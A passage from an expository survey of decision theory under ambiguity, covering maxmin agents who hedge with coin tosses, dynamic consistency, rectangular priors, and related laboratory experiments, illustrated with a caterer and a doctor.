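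The proof uses the prior that makes a high share of heads least likely, which gives heads the lowest permitted probability, 1/3, at every toss. By the ordinary law of large numbers, the long-run share of heads under this prior is exactly 1/3. Any other permitted prior makes heads at least as likely at each toss, so the long-run share can't be lower. The same argument for tails gives the upper limit.

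Suppose that each evening the probability that a caterer's client wants fish lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that it may change from one evening to the next. If the caterer always serves fish, he can be certain only that the long-run share of dinners that suit the client lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because ambiguity about the client need not average out. If he instead tosses a fresh coin every evening to decide whether to serve fish, the share converges to 0.5, because luck with the coin averages out over many dinners.

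If nothing limits how the client's taste changes, the share of good dinners may swing widely forever. For example, a client might want fish for one dinner, meat for the next 10, fish for the next 100, meat for the next 1,000, and so on. If the caterer always serves fish, the share of good dinners keeps moving between about 9% and 91%. If the caterer flips a fresh coin for each dinner, the share stays close to half after many dinners.

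Epstein and Schneider's agent sees the results of the tosses but learns nothing from them, because it doesn't understand how the coins differ well enough to form a theory that the results could test. An agent that considers the coins identical and knows their bias also learns nothing, but only because it has nothing left to learn. Epstein and Schneider also caution that their law has no direct consequences for how the agent bets, since it concerns infinite sequences, which nobody can observe.

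### A doctor with many patients

Even if ambiguity doesn't average out, an agent might fear it less when there are many cases. Safra and Segal (2020) examined this idea in *A Lot of Ambiguity* with the example of a patient who must choose between two treatments. The standard treatment has known chances, while the new one has slightly better outcomes but uncertain chances. The patient dislikes ambiguity and so prefers the standard treatment. The doctor has the same information and preferences but will treat many such patients, and expects to learn nothing about the new treatment's chances along the way. The question is whether the doctor should also prefer the standard treatment.

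The answer depends on the model of ambiguity aversion. Safra and Segal start with Choquet expected utility, in which the agent gives events weights that need not add up like probabilities. They compare these weights with the probabilities that the description suggests, such as 1/2 for each colour in an urn with two colours. Their main condition is that adding an event to another never raises the weight by more than K times the added event's suggested probability, with the same K for any number of patients. They prove that, given this condition, a risk-averse doctor with enough patients prefers the new treatment if, at the suggested probabilities, its expected value is zero and its outcomes first-order stochastically dominate the standard treatment's. Dominance here means that the new treatment's outcomes are at least as likely to exceed any given level, and more likely to exceed some.

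In one of their examples, an event with suggested probability P has weight 2P − 1 if P is above 1/2 and weight 0 otherwise. An agent that only counts successes therefore values a series by the average number of successes over the worse half of the possible results. If each patient's suggested chance of success is 1/2, the new treatment is worth 0 for one patient, 3.77 for ten and 46.0 for a hundred. These equal the fresh coin's expected after-the-toss values, because taking the smaller of K and n − K has the same effect as averaging over the worse half. A standard treatment worth 0.45 per patient is better for one patient or ten, but not for a hundred.

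Safra and Segal also consider the smooth model, in which the agent attaches probabilities to the possible chances but dislikes uncertainty about them more than ordinary risk. The doctor again comes to prefer the new treatment if this extra dislike fades for very large losses, but may keep preferring the standard one if it doesn't.

Under maxmin, repetition almost never changes the doctor's choice. Safra and Segal let each patient have any prior in the set, so in the worst case every patient has the worst prior. If the new treatment's chance of success lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the doctor counts successes, the new treatment is worth 40 for a hundred patients and the standard treatment is worth 45, so the standard treatment stays ahead however many patients there are. The new treatment overtakes every slightly worse alternative only if the doctor's risk aversion grows without limit as losses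 increase. With enough patients, a maxmin doctor may even reject a treatment that has a positive expected value at the suggested probabilities. One prior in the set that gives the treatment a negative expected value is enough for this to happen.

Tossing coins would not help this doctor, because the standard treatment doesn't do better when the new one does worse. It helps the caterer because a2 succeeds exactly when a1 fails. A doctor who tosses a fair coin for each patient guarantees only 42.5 successes in a hundred, midway between what the two treatments guarantee.

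Safra and Segal also warn against inferring preferences from averages alone. Consider a bet with equal chances of losing 100 and winning 200, and an agent whose aversion to risk doesn't depend on its wealth and is just strong enough to make it indifferent between taking and refusing the bet. Over many bets the average gain approaches 50, but the agent is still indifferent between taking any number of them and taking none, and would prefer a certain gain of 1 per bet. For such an agent, it is not enough that the fresh coin's average converges to 1/2 to show that the coin is better than a0. The comparisons with a0 here and in earlier calculations assume that, apart from ambiguity, the agent cares only about its expected total.

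### Repeated choices in experiments

*Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Liu and Colman, 2009) tested whether people mind ambiguity less when they face it many times, in two experiments with students in Taiwan and hypothetical payoffs. Some of the students chose between two urns of 100 balls. A correct guess of the colour drawn paid 500 Taiwan dollars (about US$16.50) for an urn with 50 red and 50 green balls, and 600 for an urn with unknown proportions. Each of these students chose once for a single draw and once for a series of 100 draws from the same urn. Before each draw in the series, a computer would reset the proportions in the ambiguous urn, and the student would then guess the colour.

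The other students played the head of a company choosing between two service programs that would earn the same profit if successful. Advisers put the chance of success at 50% for one program and somewhere between 40% and 80% for the other. In the repeated version, the choice applied to subsidiaries in ten other countries, and success in one did not affect the chances in another.

| Experiment | Task | Participants | Ambiguous option, single choice | Ambiguous option, repeated choice |
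|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urns | 69 | 32% | 51% |
| 1 | Marketing | 69 | 57% | 71% |
| 2 | Urns | 118 | 38% | 53% |
| 2 | Marketing | 125 | 38% | 68% |

In the first experiment, everyone made the single choice first. The second experiment varied the order, which did not significantly affect the urn choices, and repetition again made the ambiguous option more popular. In the second experiment's marketing task, 48 of the 78 people who avoided the ambiguous program in the single choice chose it in the repeated one, while 10 of the other 47 did the reverse. People who chose the ambiguous option for the series were more confident in that choice than in their single choice. Among those who switched to the ambiguous urn in the first experiment, average confidence rose from 56% to 70%.

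Liu and Colman conclude that repetition reduces ambiguity aversion. They suggest that people who expect bad luck in a single gamble may expect good and bad luck to balance out in a long series. But the experiments can't separate this from a change in attitudes to ordinary risk. The ambiguous urn paid more, so if all proportions are equally likely, its expected payoff is 300 per draw, compared with 250 for the other urn. It has a 50% chance of paying more than the other urn in a single draw, and about a 90% chance of paying more in total over 100 draws. A person with no aversion to ambiguity could therefore have a good reason to switch to the ambiguous urn when the draw is repeated.

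The second experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Its participants knew that every proportion in the urn task, and every chance of success in the marketing task, was equally likely, so they could work out that the overall chance was 50% for the urn and 60% for the program. This left little ambiguity, yet repetition had a similar effect on the urn choices and a larger one on the marketing choices.

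The urn group guessed a colour before each draw, so they could also use the caterer's hedge. Anyone who tossed a coin for each guess would have had an even chance of being right on every draw, whatever the computer did. The marketing group couldn't hedge this way, but repetition still made the ambiguous program more popular, so the effect doesn't depend on the hedge.

Both tasks presented separate ambiguous cases, since the computer reset the urn before each draw and the countries were independent. The tasks were therefore closer to a changing reward than to a fixed one. A better test of a fixed reward would keep the urn's proportions the same throughout and hide the results until the end. Safra and Segal cite experiments by Halevy and Feltkamp and by Epstein and Halevy in which people showed more ambiguity aversion when they drew from two urns without knowing how the urns were related. People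 may therefore respond differently when they suspect that one piece of bad luck will affect every case.

An agent can reasonably expect good and bad luck to balance out when each action has its own uncertain reward, but not when all actions share one. Suppose a doctor treats 10,000 patients with a drug and considers every success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely. The expected number of successes is 5,000 whether the patients have separate rates or share one. If each patient has a separate rate, the standard deviation is 50. If all patients share one unknown rate, it is about 580, or 5.8% of the patients, and treating more of them hardly reduces that percentage. The caterer with a fixed client is an extreme case of a shared rate, because fish is right every time or wrong every time.

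## Why a maxmin planner abandons its plan

So far, the agent has picked a schedule at the start and kept to it. But a caterer with a hundred dinners to cook can reconsider before each one. A maxmin agent that does this may drop the plan it first judged best, and may end up with a lower guarantee than if it had never reconsidered.

Two principles describe what one would normally expect of a planner. If a dynamically consistent agent judges a plan best at the start, it still judges that plan best at each later point. A consequentialist agent judges a choice only by what can still happen, and ignores what might have happened instead. (In ethics, consequentialism means something else, that the rightness of an act depends on its results.)

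An agent with a single prior satisfies both principles if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its expected total from a plan is an average over the branches of the plan, so anything that improves one branch also improves the whole. Maxmin lacks this property. For any two parts A and B of a plan,

min(A + B) ≥ min A + min B,

where each minimum runs over the candidate rewards. The left side is larger when the two parts have different worst cases, and the hedge is the gap between the two sides. If A is a dinner with a1 and B is a dinner with a2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. An agent that judges either dinner on its own therefore sees no benefit in the hedge.

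*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) explains that theories of ambiguity aversion generally have to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict. Under any definition, though, an agent can lose part of its guarantee by revising its plan.

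### Tossing the coin again

With a single dinner to cook, an agent that reconsiders after each toss may keep tossing forever, as Kuzmics and colleagues pointed out.

Charging for each toss doesn't necessarily stop the agent. If a toss costs 0.1, a new toss is still worth 0.4 after the charge, while acting on the last one is worth 0. After five tosses the agent has spent 0.5, the full value of the hedge, and still hasn't served dinner. That money is gone whatever the agent does next, so it tosses a sixth time.

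What happens in the end depends on the kind of planner. Bleichrodt and colleagues distinguish three:

- A naive planner applies the same rule afresh at every point, and doesn't foresee that it will change its mind.
- A resolute planner keeps to its original choice whatever happens.
- A consistent planner foresees which plans it would drop, and chooses among the rest.

Suppose the safe action a0, worth 0.49, is available and the caterer has time for only one toss. The naive planner tosses, sees the result and switches to a0. The resolute planner tosses and follows the result. The consistent planner takes a0 without tossing. If a0 isn't available, all three can toss and follow the result, because after heads a2 is worth no more than a1. An agent has reason to abandon the plan only when something better is available, such as a0 or another toss.

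In *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, Bade (2022) traces the difficulty to the coin's independence from the reward. To follow the plan willingly, the agent would have to prefer a1 after heads and a2 after tails. But the coin gives no information about which reward is true, so the agent has no reason to change its ranking of the actions. Bade proves that an ambiguity-averse agent can't both be fully dynamically consistent and keep its preferences unchanged after seeing an independent coin flip, unless it behaves like an agent with a single prior.

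Bade's own proposal is an agent that ignores the results of coin flips but keeps to its plans when it learns something about the world. This agent takes a0 when it is available, so its behaviour shows its ambiguity aversion, unlike the behaviour of an agent that commits to the coin.

### Coins that land before the reward is settled

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, proved that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to a coin that lands before the ambiguity resolves. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, set out the premises of this result. In the running example they are as follows:

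- The coin is independent of the reward. An agent that is indifferent between a1 and a2 before the toss is still indifferent between them afterwards.
- The agent is consequentialist about the coin. After heads, it ignores what it would have done after tails.
- The agent is dynamically consistent about the coin. If it finds two plans equally good after heads and equally good after tails, it also finds them equally good before the toss.

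The plan "a1 after heads, a2 after tails" differs from the plan "a1 either way" only after tails. After heads, both lead to a1 and the agent ignores the tails branch, so they are equally good. After tails, the first leads to a2 and the second to a1. The agent was indifferent between these actions before the toss, and the coin hasn't changed that, so the plans are again equally good. They are therefore equally good before the toss. Since "a1 either way" is worth 0, so is the first plan.

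A maxmin agent that values the toss at 1/2 has to reject one of these premises. If it tosses again after heads, it isn't dynamically consistent. If it goes ahead with a1, it isn't consequentialist, because its only reason for accepting a guarantee of 0 is that it would have taken a2 after tails. It could also reject independence and act as if heads were evidence for r1, but that would be a mistake, because the toss gives no information about the reward.

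The argument doesn't apply if the caterer learns how the coin fell only after the client's taste is revealed. The caterer then never holds a bet on fish alone while the taste is unknown, and so never has a reason to reconsider. Eichberger and colleagues show that a dynamically consistent agent can strictly prefer some randomizations of this kind.

It isn't always obvious which order applies. Monet and Vergopoulos consider a bet that pays $10 if a coin shows heads and a ball is red, or if the coin shows tails and the ball is black. One can view the coin as determining whether the player bets on red or black, which reduces the player's exposure to ambiguity. One can also view the ball as determining whether the player bets on heads or tails, which adds ambiguity because an ambiguous event selects between two bets with known chances. An ambiguity-averse player could reasonably like the bet for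 the first reason or dislike it for the second. Monet and Vergopoulos find both orders equally plausible in general, and note that many decision problems leave the order open.

Their own theory assumes that the coin lands first. In the version closest to maxmin, the agent finds the worst-case value for each result of the coin and then averages those values. If the caterer tosses for all hundred dinners before cooking the first, this gives the expected after-the-toss values calculated earlier: 46.0 for the fresh coin and 0 for the single coin.

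Such a caterer would alternate rather than toss if possible. Suppose the tosses produce a list of 46 fish dinners and 54 meat dinners, which guarantees 46. The caterer can discard the list and alternate, which guarantees 50. Alternation doesn't depend on a coin, so no toss can give the caterer a reason to abandon it. But a caterer who reconsiders between dinners may abandon it for a different reason.

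### Forgetting the first dinner

Suppose there are two dinners, the reward is fixed and the agent gets no feedback. The plan "a1, then a2" guarantees a total of 1 under either reward. The agent takes a1, then reconsiders, looking only at the second dinner. The table shows its options for that dinner, with the coin valued before it lands.

| Second dinner | Reward still to come (r1, r2) | Guarantee looking ahead | Total over both dinners (r1, r2) | Guarantee from the start |
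|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2, as planned | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a1 again | 1, 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | 0 |

When the agent considers only future reward, tossing a coin gives the best guarantee, so it abandons its plan to take a2 and tosses the coin instead. The guarantee calculated from the start then falls from 1 to 1/2.

The agent learns nothing between the two dinners. It knew from the beginning that it would take a1 first, and it still doesn't know which reward is true. It changes its mind only because it no longer counts the first dinner, which had made a2 a good choice for the second.

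An agent with a single prior can ignore past rewards. If it thinks r1 has probability q, the first dinner adds q to the expected total of every option it has left, so leaving out that amount doesn't change their order. For a maxmin agent, the first dinner adds 1 under r1 and 0 under r2. This changes which reward is the worst case, and so can change which option is best. The maxmin agent would keep its plan if it added up past rewards separately under each candidate.

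The agent's mistake is to ignore the rewards it has already earned, as ordinary planning methods routinely do. This isn't quite the same as consequentialism, which Bleichrodt and colleagues define in terms of outcomes in states that are still possible. After the first dinner, r1 and r2 are both still possible, and finishing the plan yields a total of 1 under either. An agent could therefore be consequentialist in their sense and keep to its plan, provided that it counts the whole total as the outcome.

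The loss can be much larger in a longer series. As long as at least two dinners remain, a caterer who considers only future dinners can choose fish tonight and more meat later, and this will be one of the best plans. Suppose the caterer does this on the first of a hundred evenings. On the second evening the first dinner no longer counts, so the same kind of plan is again among the best, and the caterer serves fish again. This can continue until the last dinner, when the caterer can no longer make up for anything later and tosses a coin. The expected total is then 99.5 if the client wants fish and 0.5 if the client wants meat. Each evening's plan guaranteed half of the remaining dinners, but the whole series guarantees only half a dinner instead of 50.

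Tossing a coin each evening looks equally good under the maxmin rule, so the rule doesn't force the caterer to procrastinate like this. A consistent planner, who knows that past dinners will stop counting, has a reason to toss. With two dinners, this caterer foresees a coin toss at the second, which adds 1/2 under either reward. Taking a1 at the first dinner would then guarantee only 1/2 in total, while tossing a coin at both guarantees 1. The same reasoning works for any number of dinners, so the caterer tosses a fresh coin at each one.

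Tossing a fresh coin for each dinner works here because each toss balances the two rewards without relying on other dinners. But the agent still has to follow the result after seeing how the coin lands. Alternation avoids that problem because it needs no coin, but it depends on the agent remembering the past.

A consistent planner who expects both to forget past dinners and to reconsider after every toss can use neither schedule. Suppose a safe dish is worth 0.1. At the last dinner, once the coin has landed, either risky dish guarantees 0, so the planner will take the safe one. At the dinner before, a risky dish would again add nothing to the guarantee, while the safe dish would add 0.1. Working backwards, the planner serves the safe dish at all hundred dinners for a total of 10, whereas alternation would have guaranteed 50.

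### News that makes matters less clear

A plan can also fail because the agent learns something about the ambiguous matter itself. Bade gives an example that can be adapted to the caterer. Suppose the client wants fish with a known probability of 0.6, so fish is worth 0.6 and the caterer plans to serve it. A neighbour then says which dish the client prefers. Whatever the client's taste, the neighbour is right with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

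Whether the neighbour says "meat" or "fish", the probability that the client wants fish could then be anything from 0.14 to 0.93. Serving fish now guarantees only 0.14 and serving meat only 0.07, so the caterer switches to the safe dish, which is worth 0.49. Fish was worth 0.6 before the neighbour spoke, so the caterer would have done better not to listen. Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets of priors are meant to prevent such reversals.

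### Do people treat a random draw as a hedge?

Experimenters often ask people to make several decisions and then pay them for only one, drawn at random. If an ambiguity-averse person bets on red from a bag with an unknown mix of colors in one decision, and on blue from the same bag in another, the random draw may hedge the two bets as Raiffa's coin does.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether people use the draw in this way. Each subject saw two bags with two chips each. The known bag held one red chip and one blue chip, while the unknown bag could hold any combination of the two colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant giving up €0.20 of the potential prize to avoid ambiguity.

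In the control group of 84 people, each subject picked a colour and then a bag, and this one decision always counted. In two other groups of 87, subjects chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die roll determined which choice counted. In one group, the die roll came before the choices, and its result stayed in a sealed envelope until subjects had handed in their answers. In the other, the die roll came after the chips had been drawn.

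The table compares the results with three predictions about how often ambiguity-averse people would choose the known bag every time.

| | One decision | Die before chips | Die after chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge each decision separately | baseline | no change | no change |
| People combine the decisions, and the order matters to them | baseline | no change | lower |
| People combine the decisions, and the order doesn't matter to them | baseline | lower | lower |
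| Observed share choosing only the known bag | 50% | 28.7% | 25.3% |

The share fell by almost half with either order, and the two orders did not differ significantly. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects judged each decision separately. The other half combined the decisions and accepted the draw as a hedge, even when the die had already fallen. This second group doesn't fit the result of Eichberger and colleagues, in which a consistent agent gains nothing from a coin tossed early. Kuzmics and colleagues note that subjects in several earlier experiments were also insensitive to the order.

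Careless choices could account for part of the fall, because people had to choose the known bag twice to count as ambiguity averse in the groups with the die, but only once in the control group. Entirely random choices would produce shares of 25% in the groups with the die and 50% in the control group, close to those observed. However, the full pattern of choices in the 2021 working paper by Baillon and colleagues is far from random. Of the 174 people in the two groups, 72 chose the unknown bag twice, 47 chose the known bag twice, 40 chose the known bag only for red and 15 only for blue. In two further groups with six decisions each, again between 25% and 29% showed strict ambiguity aversion. Most of the others looked neutral or only weakly averse to ambiguity, as people who hedge would, and few sought it.

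A follow-up with 215 people varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. In the theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, tossing a coin offers no protection if the ambiguous outcome is determined after the toss. Yet the share of people who showed ambiguity aversion was 11 percentage points lower in the groups with a random draw, even though the experimenter filled the bag after the draw. The evidence is weak (p = 0.093) because the pandemic cut the study short.

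Subjects in the sealed-envelope group were in nearly the same position as the caterer after a toss. When they opened their envelopes, those who had chosen the unknown bag twice held a bet on one colour with unknown chances. But they could no longer change their answers, so the experiment shows that many people accept the hedge in advance, but not how many would have kept to it after opening the envelope.

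### Who carries out the toss?

The second half of the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues bears more directly on keeping to a plan. In the groups described earlier, subjects could choose a coin toss, and the experimenter would place the resulting bet for them. In other groups, they could bet only on white, green or yellow. A video shown beforehand suggested that they imagine tossing a coin and bet according to the result, but nobody held them to it. Someone avoiding the ambiguous urn would bet on white, which had a known 49% chance.

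| What subjects saw before choosing | Bet on white, imaginary coin only | Bet on white, real coin available |
|---|---|---|
| Standard description, no video | 45% | 37% |
| Video calculating the chances for each ball colour | 27% | 29% |
| That video and the one calculating them for each side of the coin | 58% | 23% |

(The groups had between 44 and 60 members. Those in the first row saw no video, so the people with no real coin had not heard of an imaginary one either.)

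With the standard description alone, having a real coin available made no significant difference. Among participants who had watched both videos, 58% bet on white without a real coin and 23% with one. Kuzmics and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference is large (p < 0.001). They suggest that some people would value a device that carries out a random choice for them, because they can't randomize and commit to the result on their own.

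We would expect this from people who accept the hedge but foresee abandoning it. A maxmin player can't improve on the coin when someone else enforces the result. Without enforcement, a player who would reconsider after the toss should bet on white at once, just as the consistent planner takes a0. A simpler explanation is that some people may doubt they can produce a fair coin toss in their heads, in which case the hedge fails even if they would keep to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its real coin provided both the randomness and the commitment.

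The 23% who bet on white despite the real coin are hard to explain with any theory of ambiguity aversion. The experimenters had told them that the toss would come after the draw, so even an agent that values a coin only when it is tossed after the draw should have preferred the coin. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that some subjects hadn't fully understood how their choices led to winning or losing.

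### Changing a bet after the news

Bleichrodt and colleagues did let people reconsider. Their 157 subjects bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the other 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The odd-numbered and even-numbered cards had the same mix of colours. A winning bet paid €10.

Subjects first chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even won with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the proportions, while choosing red both times won with 66. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again.

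Learning whether the card is odd or even gives no information about how many cards are blue, so this news works like the result of Raiffa's coin toss. After hearing "odd", someone who had chosen the hedge was left with a bet on blue, which could win with anywhere from 1 to 67 of the 100 odd cards. A bet on red would win with 33 of them. Red therefore corresponds to a0, because it is slightly worse than the hedge before the news and safer afterwards.

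Bleichrodt and colleagues measured attitudes to ambiguity with a separate bag, which had no numbers on the cards, and classified 51 subjects as ambiguity averse and 66 as neutral. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects who started with the hedge, 17 (77%) switched to red after the news and 4 (18%) kept to their plan. Only 10% of the neutral subjects who started with the hedge switched to red.

Of all the ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Of the neutral subjects, 21% violated each. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested consequentialism by comparing the choice after the news with the choice from the separate bag, where there had been no earlier stage to ignore. In an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, subjects only imagined the news, but they also violated dynamic consistency more often than consequentialism.

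The 47% probably understates how readily ambiguity-averse people drop a hedge. Nineteen of the 51 satisfied both principles, but 18 of these had bet on red both times from the beginning, so they had no hedge to drop. They had also passed up the slightly better chance a hedge offered. This mistake cost them only about five cents on average, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't think it was worth working out why the hedge was safe.

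Subjects also didn't know they would get a second choice. The experiment therefore shows that many people behave like naive planners when given the chance to reconsider, but not whether they would have foreseen doing so. Someone who had expected to reconsider might have chosen red at once.

### What people's choices can show about how to choose

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories meant to describe people should give up dynamic consistency before consequentialism. This doesn't mean that an agent ought to do the same. In the example with two dinners, the caterer who drops the plan lowers the guarantee from 1 to 1/2, no matter how many people make the same choice.

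Choices are better evidence of how an agent ought to choose when people make them after careful thought. Kuzmics and colleagues call a decision normatively appealing if the person would still make it after thorough reflection, and they meant their videos to prompt such reflection. Since the videos changed choices without changing the payoffs, some of the original choices must have come from misunderstanding, which makes them poor evidence for any principle. Kuzmics and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck on choices with known probabilities, in which some subjects contradicted principles they had endorsed. When the experimenters pointed this out, 47% changed their choice to fit the principle and 13% withdrew the principle.

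Reflection may still not settle which principle is right. Both videos were correct, and if people find both calculations convincing, the agent has to decide which to act on.

Experiments are more useful for judging whether a plan will work when people have to carry it out. An employer who tells staff to act on a coin flip should expect many of them to drop the plan once the coin has landed, and would do better to have someone else enforce the result. Bleichrodt and colleagues similarly argue that commitment devices are more valuable to people who violate dynamic consistency than to people who violate consequentialism.

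None of the three experiments tested whether people forget the first half of a hedge, because nobody had to continue a partly completed plan. A simple test would let people bet twice on whether the same hidden ball is red or black, and offer to let a coin toss choose the second bet only after they had placed the first. Someone who has bet on red can guarantee exactly one win by betting on black next. If they use the coin instead, they may win both bets or neither.

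## Rectangular priors and what they do to the hedge

A maxmin agent drops its plan when the worst case for the whole plan is no longer the worst case for the part that remains. As one remedy, *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) gives the agent a set of priors large enough that it never wants to revise the plan it first thought best. The agent still ranks plans by their lowest expected value, but enlarging the set changes what plans are worth at the start, and a coin flip can lose all its value.

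### Beliefs built one step at a time

Epstein and Schneider picture the future as a tree. Each piece of news sends the agent down one branch, and the information structure specifies which branches there are and when the agent learns which one it is on. A plan assigns a payoff to every point of the tree. The agent ranks plans at every point, and these rankings must satisfy five axioms:

- **Conditional preference.** The ranking at a point depends only on what the agent knows there, and ignores payoffs on branches that it has ruled out.
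- **Multiple priors.** At each point the ranking satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, so the agent is a maxmin agent throughout.
- **Risk preference.** The agent ranks lotteries with known chances in the same way everywhere in the tree.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If two plans agree up to now, and one will be at least as good in the next period whatever happens, it is at least as good now. It is strictly better now if it will be strictly better after some news that the agent thinks possible.
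- **Full support.** The agent treats no event in the tree as impossible.

The first axiom is consequentialism, so the list includes both of the principles that ambiguity-averse agents generally can't combine. An agent can satisfy both here because it only has to be consistent for one information structure, fixed in advance.

Suppose the next piece of news is either F or F′. A prior then has three parts: the probabilities it gives to F and F′, which are its one-step-ahead belief, its conditional probabilities after F, and its conditional probabilities after F′. Putting the three parts of one prior back together returns the same prior. But an agent with many priors can also take the parts from three different ones, *m*, *p* and *p*′, and form the mixture

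m(F) × p(· | F) + m(F′) × p′(· | F′).

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every such mixture at every point of the tree. Any set contains the mixtures whose parts all come from one prior, so rectangularity requires it to also contain those whose parts come from different priors.

Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent satisfies the five axioms exactly when it has a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors with no zero probabilities, updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule, and values a plan by its lowest expected discounted utility under the updated priors. The updating rule is useful in itself because decision theorists have proposed several ways to update a set of priors and haven't agreed on one. With a single prior, the theorem reduces to the familiar argument for Bayes' rule.

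The value of a plan at time t then follows from its values one period later:

V(t) = min E[ u(t) + β V(t + 1) ],

where u(t) is the utility the agent receives now, β is the discount factor and the minimum runs over one-step-ahead beliefs only. This works because the agent can choose the three parts of a mixture independently. To find the worst case for a whole plan, it can find the worst conditional probabilities after F, then the worst after F′, and finally the worst probabilities for F and F′ themselves. Improving the plan after F can't make the result lower, so a better continuation never makes for a worse plan.

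If a set of priors isn't rectangular, the worst prior after F may differ from the worst prior after F′, and the set may contain no prior that combines the two. The plan's worst-case value is then higher than the value calculated by taking the worst case separately in each branch. A hedge between branches takes advantage of this difference, which is zero when the set is rectangular.

Any one-step-ahead beliefs determine a unique rectangular set, which can be found by working backwards through the tree. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity rises or falls by one each period, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies in some interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, whatever happened before. Their agent with a series of unrelated coins has beliefs of the same kind. The interval may also depend on history, for instance by widening after a surprise.

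If a set isn't rectangular, keeping its one-step-ahead beliefs and adding all the missing mixtures gives its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

### An urn with three colours

Epstein and Schneider use a version of another of Ellsberg's urns to show what the hull can change. Of its 90 balls, 30 are red and the rest are blue or green. The agent thinks that the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2, which corresponds to 15 to 45 blue balls. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its colour.

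Two bets each pay 1, one on "blue or green" and the other on "red or green". At the start, "blue or green" is worth 2/3, since exactly 60 balls win. "Red or green" is worth 1/2, because there may be 45 blue balls, which lose. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't green, the bets become a bet on blue and a bet on red. Blue now has a probability of at least 1/3 and red of at least 2/5, so the agent prefers red. If the ball is green, both bets pay 1. The agent starts out preferring "blue or green", although it knows that "red or green" will look at least as good whatever it learns.

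| Bet | At the start, original priors | After "not green" | At the start, rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

Under the original priors, the probability that the ball isn't green lies between 1/2 and 5/6, and the probability of blue given "not green" lies between 1/3 and 3/5. These two numbers rise and fall together, because both depend on how many blue balls there are. The hull treats them as separate. It includes a prior that combines the highest probability of "not green" with the lowest probability of blue after that news, which makes "blue or green" worth

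1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9.

The same calculation for "red or green" gives 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/2, as before. The agent now prefers "red or green" from the beginning and has no reason to change its mind.

The prior behind the figure of 4/9 describes an urn with 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green balls, which is impossible because the agent knows that there are 30 red balls. Across the whole hull, the number of red balls ranges from 18 to 50.

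Using the hull also doesn't secure the 2/3 guarantee that "blue or green" offered. If an agent with the original priors takes this bet and switches to red on hearing "not green", it is guaranteed only 1/2. An agent with the hull chooses the bet worth 1/2 from the start, so it avoids changing its mind but gets no higher guarantee.

This depends on what the agent learns first. If it first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because all the priors in it assign red probability 1/3. "Blue or green" would then keep its value of 2/3.

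The neighbour from Bade's example has the same effect on the caterer. If the caterer expects the neighbour's unreliable report, the hull makes fish worth 0.14 from the start instead of 0.6, so the caterer plans to serve the safe dish, worth 0.49, and keeps to that plan. A caterer who could choose whether to hear the report would still prefer not to. Using the hull keeps the plan stable within each information structure, but unwanted news can still lower the best available guarantee.

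### One coin flip under the hull

In the running example with one episode, a fair coin determines whether the agent takes a1 or a2, the agent sees how it lands, and the true reward is revealed afterwards. Under every original prior, the coin is independent of the reward, so r1 has the same probability q after heads as after tails. The coin is then worth 1/2.

The hull lets the probability of r1 differ between heads and tails. Its worst prior makes r2 certain after heads, when the agent takes a1, and r1 certain after tails, when it takes a2. The value of the toss is

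1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.

If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the toss is worth 0.4 under the hull, the same as either action alone. (Full support rules out probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. If q runs from 0.001 to 0.999 instead, the toss is worth 0.001.)

This is an instance of Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey's result that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to a coin that lands first. With the hull as its set of priors, such an agent has to act as if the client's taste might depend on the caterer's coin, even though the client settled on a taste long ago and has never seen the coin.

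Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, give an urn example with the same structure. The urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. The agent first learns whether the drawn ball is in the red-blue pair or the yellow-pink pair, each with probability 1/2, and later learns its exact colour. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability 1/2 whatever the proportions. But once the agent learns the pair, it becomes a bet on blue alone or on yellow alone, and either may be worthless. Under the hull, the bet is worth 0 from the start.

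An agent that tries to become consistent by dropping priors instead of adding them may have to drop all but one, because, as Ceron and Vergopoulos point out, some sets contain no rectangular subset except single priors. This is true of the coin. If the probability of r1 must be the same after heads and tails, and the set must also contain every combination of its values, then that probability can have only one value, and the agent has to give up its ambiguity altogether.

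### Many flips

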